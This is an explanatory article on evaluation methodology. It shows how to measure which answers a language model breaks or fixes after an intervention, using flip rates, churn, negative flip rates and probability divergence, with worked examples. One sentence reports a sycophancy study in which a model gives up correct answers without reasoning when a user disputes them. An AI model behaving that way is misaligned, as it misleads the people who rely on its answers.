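# Measuring What an Intervention Breaks: Flip Rates, Churn and Regression Tests for Language Models

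## Comparing a model's answers before and after a change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually change a model after training it. They correct facts in it, train it further, shrink it to save money, replace it with a newer release or rewrite its instructions. An intervention is any such deliberate change to the model or to how it runs.

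An intervention that corrects some of a model's wrong answers will often make some of its right answers wrong. The usual summary, the change in average accuracy, shows only the net effect. Researchers find out what an intervention damaged by comparing the model's answers to each question before and after the change.

### The interventions and their usual tests

A knowledge edit alters a model to change its answer about one fact. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that must complete "The current British Prime Minister is" with a new name. The basic score is edit success, the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer. Editing researchers also look for damage. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tests rewordings of the edited question, then unrelated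 questions such as the capital of France, where the answer should still be Paris.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its parameters. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed direction to these activations to strengthen or weaken a trait such as concision or refusal. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), developers usually check for side effects only after steering, and on a few hand-picked measures.

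Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach it to follow instructions or write better code. The natural test is whether the model improved at the intended task. A version update replaces a model with its successor, usually from the same family. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) observe that developers judge each release almost entirely by average accuracy.

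Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). The aim is to change nothing else. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test, which is to run the original and compressed models on standard benchmarks and, if their accuracies are close, assume that the loss of quality is negligible. A prompt change rewrites the model's instructions without altering the model itself, and people also tend to judge it by an overall score.

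The target behavior is what the developers set out to change, and everything else the model does is off-target. A model can score perfectly on a test of the target behavior while its off-target answers go wrong without anyone noticing.

### Putting the same questions to both models

Paired evaluation means asking a model the same questions before and after the intervention, grading both sets of answers against the same key, and comparing the results question by question.

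Everything except the intervention has to stay fixed, or other differences can change the answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark under different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Almost every answer in the eight-token run was cut off before it reached a result. Anyone who paired the two runs would count more than 1,200 answers as repaired, even though the model was the same in both.

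Grading can mislead in the same way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The comparison must also exclude any question that lacks a usable result before or after the change. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) compared prompts on a 40-question privacy test. The model's provider blocked some requests, so they counted only the 38 questions that they could grade under both prompts.

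Each question then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a team puts 1,000 questions to a model, makes its intervention, and asks the same 1,000 again:

| | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 660 | 40 (breaks) | 700 |
| **Incorrect before** | 60 (fixes) | 240 | 300 |
| **Total** | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A break is a question that the model answered correctly before the intervention and incorrectly after it. A fix is the reverse. Other names for breaks and fixes are negative and positive flips, regressions and recoveries, and, in work on fine-tuning, forgetting and backward transfer. Together, the 100 breaks and fixes are the discordant items, which exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

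Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. It is (660 + 40) / 1,000 before the intervention and (660 + 60) / 1,000 after it, where 660 answers are correct both times, 40 are correct only before and 60 are correct only after. The difference is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or fixes minus breaks as a share of all answers. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to work out the 40 and the 60.

A break can be a plain mistake, as in three examples Sheng and Lu give from the update of Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model chose the blue whale, which the answer key marks as correct, and the new one chose the howler monkey. On a word problem about a teacher's weekly income, the old model gave the correct answer, 7,425, while the new one gave 2,925, which results from counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. The third task was to write a short program that counts collisions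 between two lines of cars. The old model's code passed the tests, but the new model's code used the wrong formula.

A model's answer can also change without changing the grade. In the example, the model got 240 questions wrong both times, but on 25 of them it gave a different wrong answer after the change. Dutta and colleagues did not count these changes as flips and reported them separately. Counting them would have raised the number of flips by 19% on one multiple-choice benchmark and 43% on another. In the example, it would raise the number by 25%, from 100 to 125.

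An answer's wording can change while the answer stays correct. When Verma switched on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing computation for prompts that begin with the same text, the wording of Qwen3-8B's answers changed on 46.9% of GSM8K questions. Only about 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right. Counting changed texts would therefore have made a nearly harmless change look drastic. Accuracy changed by only a tenth of a percentage point, which hides the fact that about 3% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

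### One net gain, many possible tables

The 20 extra correct answers in the example could have come about in other ways:

| Breaks | Fixes | Right both times | Wrong both times | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 700 | 280 | 70% | 72% |
| 40 | 60 | 660 | 240 | 70% | 72% |
| 200 | 220 | 500 | 80 | 70% | 72% |

With no breaks, the new model correctly answers every question the old one did, plus 20 more. With 200 breaks, it fails on more than a quarter of the questions the old model got right. There could be as many as 280 breaks, because the old model had 300 wrong answers that could be fixed and the net gain is 20. Between 20 and 580 answers could therefore have changed between right and wrong. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, do the same calculation for a classifier whose accuracy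 rises from 90% to 91%, and find that between 1% and 19% of its predictions may have changed. The upper figure is the sum of the two error rates, 10% and 9%, so the uncertainty is widest for models that still make many mistakes.

Real interventions fall throughout this range. Mitra and Mahmud had one model rewrite the prompts of another. On the privacy test, a new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed 10 of the 38 questions and broke none. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed 31 questions and broke 23, so 54 of the 393 results changed, for a net gain of eight. On a small test of hearsay law, a new prompt for the same model fixed eight questions and broke nine. These are single runs on short tests, so chance may account for some of the changes.

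Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of a single model, made by the methods GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The GPTQ version scored 0.58 percentage points higher. It alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the AWQ version alone solved 8.5%. The share of problems that only one version solved was therefore about 30 times the gap between the scores. Singh picked this case because it is easy to read, but its ratio was the highest of the eight cases in the experiment, where the median was about 13.

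A model that answers a little differently every time can produce breaks and fixes by chance. To rule this out, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift passed a statistical test. They compared three upgrade paths on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on 100 hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, with 17 problems reliably better and 6 reliably worse. Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks on which the models could still get better or worse, so an easier test would probably show fewer reliable gains and losses.

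Asking each question several times can also reveal a slight improvement across all questions, which would look like scattered flips with only one answer per question. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean* that a rise of two points might come from this kind of improvement, from a large improvement on a few questions, or from gains and losses that nearly cancel. Anyone who depends on the old behavior would most welcome the slight improvement across all questions.

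### Why a gain on one question does not make up for a loss on another

Average accuracy treats all questions as interchangeable, which is reasonable when every question tests the same skill. If the skill is recognizing cats in photographs, for example, 72 right out of 100 is better than 70, and it hardly matters which photographs they were. Dutta and colleagues likewise grant that accuracy alone may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the task the model will be used for.

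Knowledge is different because gaining one fact does not make up for losing another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one American president does not compensate for forgetting another, and that remembering a rule of one programming library does not help someone who needs the commands of a particular cloud service. A person who asks about the lost fact gets a wrong answer, even if the model now answers someone else's question correctly.

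Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions from four fields. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall, improving in economics, law and psychology but getting worse in physics. Someone who chose a model for physics by its overall score would therefore have picked the one that was worse at physics.

An update can also make users' expectations of a model wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a program that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then ships a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the program's predictions for those patients, even though they are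 now the least reliable.

They tested the idea with paid participants in a simple game. An artificial assistant judged whether objects were defective, and the player either accepted its verdict or worked out the answer at a cost. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so always trusting an assistant that was right 80% of the time earned nothing on average. Players made money only by learning where the assistant failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better when the update added no new kinds of error, but when it did add them, players did worse than those who kept the old assistant, because they had to learn its weak spots afresh. The game involved no language model, and its heavy penalty for misplaced trust was meant to imitate high-stakes work. With milder penalties, the extra accuracy might have outweighed the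 harm from new kinds of error.

Software can depend on a model's old behavior, just as people do. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) reports that prompts that worked with GPT-4o did not work as expected with GPT-5 or needed further adjustment, and it recommends using one fixed model version throughout development. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) uses language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right wrong.

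Reverting to the old model also breaks answers, because it undoes the fixes along with the breaks. In the 1,000-question example, reverting would restore 40 correct answers and lose 60, and by then someone may be relying on those 60. The same relevance study measured both directions for one pair of models. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, and moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

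### How much changed, how much got worse, and how much would have changed anyway

In the example, 100 questions changed grade and another 25 changed from one wrong answer to another, so 125 answers changed in total. The amount of change is the most important measure for compression. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate its original as closely as possible, and by that standard even a corrected answer counts as a departure.

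How much got worse depends only on the 40 breaks, the questions the model answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. They are 4% of all 1,000 questions but about 5.7% of the 700 that the model used to get right, so readers need to know the divisor to interpret the percentage.

An unchanged model does not always repeat its answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting one compressed model flipped 20 of its 2,400 decisions, although restarts under another serving program flipped none. At a rate of 20 in 2,400, about eight of the 100 flips in the example would have happened without any intervention. The problem is much worse for small interventions. The mildest compression in that study, to eight bits, flipped only 1.05 times as many decisions as the restart did.

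## Flip, churn and negative-flip rates, and what each divides by

Researchers compute several rates from the counts of breaks and fixes, and an intervention can look mild or serious depending on which one they choose. In the 1,000-question example, the 40 breaks are 4.0% of all questions but 14.3% of the new model's mistakes.

All the rates come from the same few counts. Let N be the number of questions (1,000), R the number the model got right both times (660), b the breaks (40), f the fixes (60) and W the number it got wrong both times (240). On c of those W questions (25), it gave a different wrong answer after the change.

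| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | (b + f + c) / N | 125 / 1,000 = 12.5% |
| Flip rate | (b + f) / N | 100 / 1,000 = 10.0% |
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | b / N | 40 / 1,000 = 4.0% |
| Break rate among previously correct items | b / (R + b) | 40 / 700 = 5.7% |
| Fix rate among previously wrong items | f / (W + f) | 60 / 300 = 20.0% |
| Negative flip impact | b / (W + b) | 40 / 280 = 14.3% |
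| Breaks per fix | b / f | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |

Churn is the only measure in the table that doesn't need an answer key, because it is calculated by comparing the two sets of answers. When questions have two possible answers, as in a yes/no test, a changed answer always changes the grade, so churn equals the flip rate.

### Where the measures came from

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the expected share of examples on which an old and a new classifier disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Madani and colleagues, who called it disagreement.

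Part of the motive was to reduce the labeling needed to show that a new classifier is better. Developers can run both classifiers on a large set of unlabeled examples and label only those on which the classifiers disagree. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%. If churn is 1%, the new classifier is right in every disagreement, and labeling ten of them is enough to show that it is better. If churn is 19%, it is right in only 10 of every 19 disagreements, and developers have to label almost 1,000 of them.

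Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Their example was photo software whose new version makes mistakes on old photos that the previous version got right. They divided the number of such breaks by the total number of test images. They also compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both networks were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Assuming equal numbers of breaks and fixes, replacing one network with the other would give an NFR of 5.2%.

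They also showed that developers can reduce breaks without improving accuracy. Two smaller networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, and replacing the first with the second broke 6.44% of all answers. They then trained the second network to imitate the first, especially on images the first had classified correctly. Its error rate rose slightly, to 30.47%, but the NFR fell to 2.35%. A low NFR alone doesn't justify an update, because an exact copy of the old model has an NFR of zero and fixes nothing.

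*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) brought the measure to language tasks and kept the same divisor. In one task, models judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Moving from a smaller to a larger version of BERT, an early language model, raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.82% of the answers, about eight times the gain. Because the gain equals fixes minus breaks, the larger model must have fixed about 3.17%, so roughly 6% of the grades changed in total.

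### One name for several quantities

Sheng and Lu also report a "negative flip rate", but they divide the number of breaks by the number of questions the old model answered correctly. They wanted to predict which of those correct answers an update would break, so they left out the questions the old model got wrong.

Dividing the original NFR by the old model's accuracy converts it to their version: 4.0% / 0.70 = 5.7%. The gap between the two rates grows as the old model's accuracy falls. In one of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, the old model had solved only 43 of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. Ten breaks there would be 23% of the solved tasks but only 6% of the whole set. If a team tests only cases that the old model handles correctly, the two rates are equal because they have the same divisor.

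"Flip rate" has even more meanings. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on false replacements for known facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about other facts that the models had answered correctly before the training. Their flip rate is the share of those facts that the models got wrong afterward, which was about 36% across roughly 139,000 pairs of an altered fact and a tested one. This rate counts only breaks, because none of the tested answers was wrong to begin with.

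*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of challenges after which a model revises its answer, whether or not the grade changes, which is closer to churn. It also separates the cases by whether the first answer was right, to get a break rate among previously correct answers and a fix rate among previously wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, explain why that separation matters when a user disputes a model's answer. They replayed such exchanges about 760,000 times with eleven models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written work. A single flip rate counts both changes as flips.

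"Churn" is ambiguous too. Mitra and Mahmud use it for questions whose grade changed, which Dutta and colleagues call flips in their study of compression. Applied to the example, the published definitions give these results:

| Authors or study | Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Churn | Changed answers / all questions | 12.5% |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Churn | Changed grades / all questions | 10.0% |
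| Dutta and colleagues | Flips | Changed grades / all questions | 10.0% |
| *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* | Flip rate | Changed answers / all challenges | 12.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flip rate | Breaks / previously correct | 5.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative flip rate | Breaks / all questions | 4.0% |
| Sheng and Lu | Negative flip rate | Breaks / previously correct | 5.7% |

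### How accuracy limits each rate

The two accuracies do not determine churn, but they do set a minimum and a maximum. Accuracy changes by (f − b) / N, while churn is (f + b + c) / N, where c counts the changed wrong answers. Because f + b is never smaller than the difference between f and b, churn is at least as large as the change in accuracy, whether accuracy rises or falls.

If each question has exactly one correct answer, churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. When the models answer differently, at least one of them must be wrong, so every changed answer counts towards at least one of those error rates. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give a formal proof.

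When accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, if the new model corrects some of the old one's mistakes and otherwise repeats its answers, or as high as 19%, if the two models never fail on the same question. In the 1,000-question example, churn is 12.5%, much closer to the minimum of 2% than to the maximum of 58%.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier that reached about 91.7% accuracy each time. At that accuracy, churn between two copies could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. They measured about 8% with the usual randomness in training, and zero when they removed all the randomness, which they managed only on CPUs, not GPUs. Accuracy was practically the same in both cases.

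Low accuracy on very hard tests also limits the flip rate. A question flips only if exactly one of the two models gets it right, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of their accuracies. If accuracy goes from 10% to 12%, at most 22% of the grades can have changed, even if every answer is different.

Because these limits depend on accuracy, comparing raw churn between an easy test and a hard one can mislead. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a measure that corrects for this by rescaling the observed disagreement so that the smallest value the error rates allow becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. In the example, the result is (12.5 − 2) / (58 − 2), or about 0.19.

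The NFR can't exceed the new model's error rate, because every break is a mistake by the new model. A new model that is wrong 2% of the time will have an NFR of 2% or less, even if it makes none of the old model's mistakes. The NFR also can't be smaller than any fall in accuracy. If accuracy drops by three points, at least 3% of the answers broke.

Yan and colleagues correct for this with a relative NFR, which divides the NFR by the value expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. That value is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In the example, it is 0.70 × 0.28 = 19.6%, and the observed NFR of 4.0% is about a fifth of that.

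The correction can change how an update looks. When Yan and colleagues replaced their small network with a retrained copy of itself, the NFR was 6.44%. When they replaced it with a larger network of a different design, the NFR was 4.03%, which is 37% lower. The relative NFR fell by only 17%, from 30.5% to 25.2%, because much of the apparent improvement came from the larger network making fewer mistakes overall.

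In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) instead divide the number of breaks by the new model's total mistakes. The result, which they call the negative flip impact, is the share of the new model's mistakes that are on inputs the old model got right. In one test, models turned spoken-style requests into commands for a virtual assistant. A larger model was 1.3 points more accurate than the smaller one it replaced and had an NFR of only 3.3%, but a quarter of its mistakes were on requests the smaller model had got right.

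*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed two scores that use the same divisors but count outcomes that stay the same. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, or 94.3% in the example. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, or 85.7%.

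They recommend reporting both, because the first can look excellent even when most of the new model's mistakes are ones the old model didn't make. Suppose an old model gets 985 of 1,000 questions right. The new model fixes 13 of the 15 mistakes but breaks six other answers, so it gets 992 right. It has kept 99.4% of the old model's correct answers, but six of its eight mistakes, or 75%, are new.

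To show the harm a new mistake can do, Srivastava and colleagues imagine a company that checks scanned receipts against a list of fake business names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. An update makes the scanning software better overall but worse at recognizing zeros, so it reads the fake name as the real one and the fraudulent receipt passes.

### Why a few percent of breaks can cancel a third of the fixes

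The break rate among previously correct answers and the fix rate among previously wrong ones apply to groups of different sizes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows what follows from this in a study of self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its answer without any new information. Zhang calls the two measures the harm rate and the recovery rate, and relates them to the change in accuracy:

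change in accuracy = (1 − old accuracy) × fix rate − old accuracy × break rate

In the 1,000-question example this is 0.30 × 20% − 0.70 × 5.7%, or 6% − 4% = 2%.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) |
| Fixes | 122 (35.0% of wrong answers) | 381 (35.0% of wrong answers) |
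| Breaks | 159 (5.4% of right answers) | 44 (19.1% of right answers) |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

Both models fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger model broke a much smaller share of its right answers, but it lost accuracy while the smaller model gained a great deal. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages, the larger model started with only 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones, so it could break at most 4.2% of the right ones without losing accuracy. The smaller model started with only 230 right answers, so it would have gained accuracy even if it had broken all of them.

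The effect is even stronger for very accurate models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems at first and 1,216 after reconsidering. It fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and broke 31 of its 1,220 right ones (2.5%). A length limit may have caused some of these flips, since it cut off about half of the first attempts before the model had finished reasoning.

The break and fix rates measured on one model therefore can't predict the net effect on another. If a model started at 90% accuracy instead of 70%, an intervention with the example's rates would fix 20 of 100 wrong answers but break about 51 of 900 right ones, lowering accuracy by about three points. The numbers of fixes and breaks would be equal at a starting accuracy of about 78%.

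### Ratios built on small counts

Breaks per fix is easy to understand, but it becomes unstable when there are few fixes. Cormier and colleagues use the inverse, fixes per break, and call it the win-loss ratio. In the example it is 60 / 40 = 1.5.

On short tests, a single answer can noticeably change such ratios, as Mitra and Mahmud's experiments with rewritten prompts show. They had GPT-5 revise another model's prompt up to three times. From the second round on, GPT-5 received a list of the questions that its previous revision had fixed and broken. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the final prompt fixed three answers and broke four, or 1.33 breaks per fix. With one fewer break, the ratio would have been 1.0. On the privacy test, one new prompt fixed ten answers and broke none, so breaks per fix is zero and the win-loss ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

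Dividing all the flips by the net change has the same weakness. In five of Mitra and Mahmud's nine comparisons, at least five questions changed grade for every one gained or lost overall. The highest ratio, 17, came from the hearsay test, where eight of the 49 questions were fixed and nine were broken, a net loss of one. With one more fix, the net change would have been zero and the ratio undefined. Reporting the counts of fixes and breaks avoids this problem and lets a reader work out how uncertain the result is.

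### Changes that leave the grade alone

Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that these changes matter because people may have learned to cope with a model's familiar mistakes. Someone who knows that a model always confuses two product names can correct for it, but that knowledge doesn't help if the model starts to confuse a different pair.

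For multiple-choice tests, they propose counting every question on which the new model's answer is both wrong and different from the old model's. In the example, this count includes the 40 breaks and the 25 questions where one wrong answer replaced another, so the rate is 65 / 1,000 = 6.5%. Unlike churn, it excludes the fixes.

When a question has several correct answers, a model's answer can also change from one to another. A flip rate doesn't count this change, but churn does if the comparison treats the two answers as different. Churn can then exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because the models can disagree and both be right.

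### Scores that have no right or wrong

Summaries, translations and advice are usually scored on a scale, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a break. Echterhoff and colleagues count any drop. They score summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. Changing a few words can alter that score, so almost every new summary may count as a gain or a loss, and a tiny drop counts as much as a large one. They therefore also report the average gain and the average loss.

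The usual alternative is a pass mark. Mitra and Mahmud used one for their privacy test, which gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 that rewards usefulness and penalizes leaked personal details. They counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.7. A fall from 0.71 to 0.69 therefore counts as a break, but a fall from 0.69 to 0.10 does not, because the answer was already incorrect.

A cutoff can make the model whose probabilities shifted more appear to have changed less. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models decided how to allocate medical care between two people, and a decision flipped when the probability of choosing Person B crossed 0.5. Information about caregiving produced the study's largest average shift in probability in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it flipped only 19% of that model's decisions, compared with 81% of GPT-5-mini's. DeepSeek V4 Flash's probability sometimes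 started so far below 0.5 that even a large increase left it below the cutoff. Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoid the cutoff by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to every possible answer.

The unit of scoring matters as well. Cai and colleagues tested programs that analyze a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. They graded one update in two ways, first requiring every link in a sentence to be right and then grading each word separately:

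| | Whole sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| New model's error rate | 34% | 8% |
| Negative flip rate | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Negative flip impact | 11% | 26% |

The NFR is higher for whole sentences, but the negative flip impact is higher for single words. The new program made so few mistakes on single words that the breaks were a larger share of those mistakes.

### Choosing a measure

Churn is the right measure when the aim is to leave the model's answers alone, as in compression. It is also the only one available when nobody has labeled the answers. The flip rate is a good substitute if only the grades matter. Neither measures quality. In a side experiment on the hearsay test, Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-5 the list of fixed and broken questions in some runs and withheld it in others. An average of 3.1 practice questions changed grade per round with the list, compared with 5.2 without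 it, but accuracy on the final test fell by more than five points in both cases. Five runs of each kind is a small sample, but it is enough to show that fewer flips need not mean a better prompt.

Dividing the breaks by all questions estimates how often users will meet a newly broken answer, if the test resembles real use. Dividing by the previously correct answers measures how much of the old model's ability was lost. On multiple-choice tests, some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, which researchers who study forgetting try to subtract. If people or other software have adapted to the old model's mistakes, the negative flip impact shows what share of the new model's mistakes are new to them. The relative NFR is fairer than the plain NFR for comparing updates of models with different accuracies.

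Deciding whether to keep an intervention requires counting both breaks and fixes and judging how much each matters. Zhang gives a formula that can weigh a break more heavily than a fix, although the self-correction study tests only equal weights. In the example, with 60 fixes and 40 breaks, the intervention has a net benefit as long as a break does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a fix does good. If a break did twice as much harm, the net gain of 20 answers would become a loss equivalent to 20 fixes.

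## Why small perturbations flip answers in both directions

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option and answers with the most probable one. The margin is the gap between the highest probability and the second highest. Suppose a model gives option A 50%, option B 40% and the other two options 5% each, a margin of 10 points. An intervention that moves four points from A to B doesn't change the answer, but one that moves six does. The change is a break if A is correct and a fix if B is correct. The intervention need not be related to the subject of the question.

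Compression shows this most clearly because its developers don't want any answers to change. Rounding billions of parameters slightly changes nearly every probability, and the answers with the smallest margins flip.

### Why fixes nearly keep up with breaks

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization methods to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only the 8-bit version of GPTQ caused a negligible number of flips. Flips were more common on harder tests. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge.

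Surprisingly many wrong answers became right, given that the models usually started with more right answers than wrong ones. Also, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues use margins to explain why flips in the two directions nearly balance. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. A 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Across 25 combinations of model and method, wrong answers changed between 1.45 and 4.9 times as often as right ones, and at least twice as often in 16 of the 25. When a wrong answer changed, it became right somewhat more than a third of the time, because the remaining options were not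 equally likely.

These effects narrow the gap between breaks and fixes but don't always close it, because the balance depends on starting accuracy. If compression changes 4% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 40% of the changed wrong answers become right, breaks and fixes are equal at a starting accuracy of 50%. At 70%, breaks outnumber fixes by more than two to one, but accuracy falls by only 1.6 points.

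The balance between answers fixed and answers broken also depends on how strong the perturbation is. A weak one mostly flips answers where two options nearly tie. If one of the two is correct, a well-calibrated model will have picked it about half the time, so these flips fix about as many answers as they break. A stronger perturbation also flips answers with wider margins, where the model was usually right, so a larger share of its flips break correct answers.

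Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that a developer can train another model on the better ones or pick the best of several. A reward model is right when it gives the better of two answers the higher score. They compressed one small reward model with four different 4-bit methods and tested it on 2,985 pairs of answers:

| Method | Flip rate | Breaks | Fixes | Change in accuracy |
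|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 4.0% | 60 | 59 | −0.03 points |
| FP4 | 7.0% | 136 | 72 | −2.1 points |
| INT4 rounding | 7.0% | 128 | 82 | −1.5 points |
| GPTQ | 9.2% | 200 | 74 | −4.2 points |

The gentlest method broke almost exactly as many answers as it fixed, while the one with the most flips broke nearly three for every one it fixed. Milder 8-bit compression also keeps breaks and fixes balanced. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), it changed the accuracy of three models by at most 0.018 points over 307,900 decisions, although between 948 and 1,240 decisions per model changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right.

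### Measuring movement before an answer flips

Two distance measures compare the full sets of probabilities instead of only the top choices. If p is the original model's probability for each option and q is the changed model's, then

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities, giving more weight to options the original model favored. Both are zero when the probabilities are identical, and neither needs an answer key. When four points move from A to B in the opening example, total variation is 0.04 and KL divergence is about 0.0036. The flip rate doesn't change because A is still the top answer, although its margin has shrunk from ten points to two.

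*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on French questions with some of the accents removed. On one arithmetic question, Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer after the first few accents were removed, but the probability it gave that answer had already changed. When one more accent was removed, the model chose a wrong answer.

Probabilities can also become inaccurate while almost every answer stays the same. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, removed six of the 28 layers of a small model that chooses among listed options. Fewer than 1% of its answers changed on familiar kinds of question. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%, which matters to anyone who acts only on confident answers. Rescaling all the probabilities with a single number corrected most of this error.

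Dutta and colleagues found that ranking compressed models by KL divergence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by flip rate. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.981, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with their originals, token by token. The alterations included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise. The share of tokens on which the top choice changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore usually means that about 3% of the top choices changed.

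This pattern has been observed but isn't mathematically necessary. Felicio proves only that a top choice can't change unless total variation at that point is at least half the margin. That bound allows many more flips than compression causes. The pattern fails for some interventions. When Khan and Tiwari deleted layers, a typical ratio was 0.07, because the probabilities moved a long way without changing their order.

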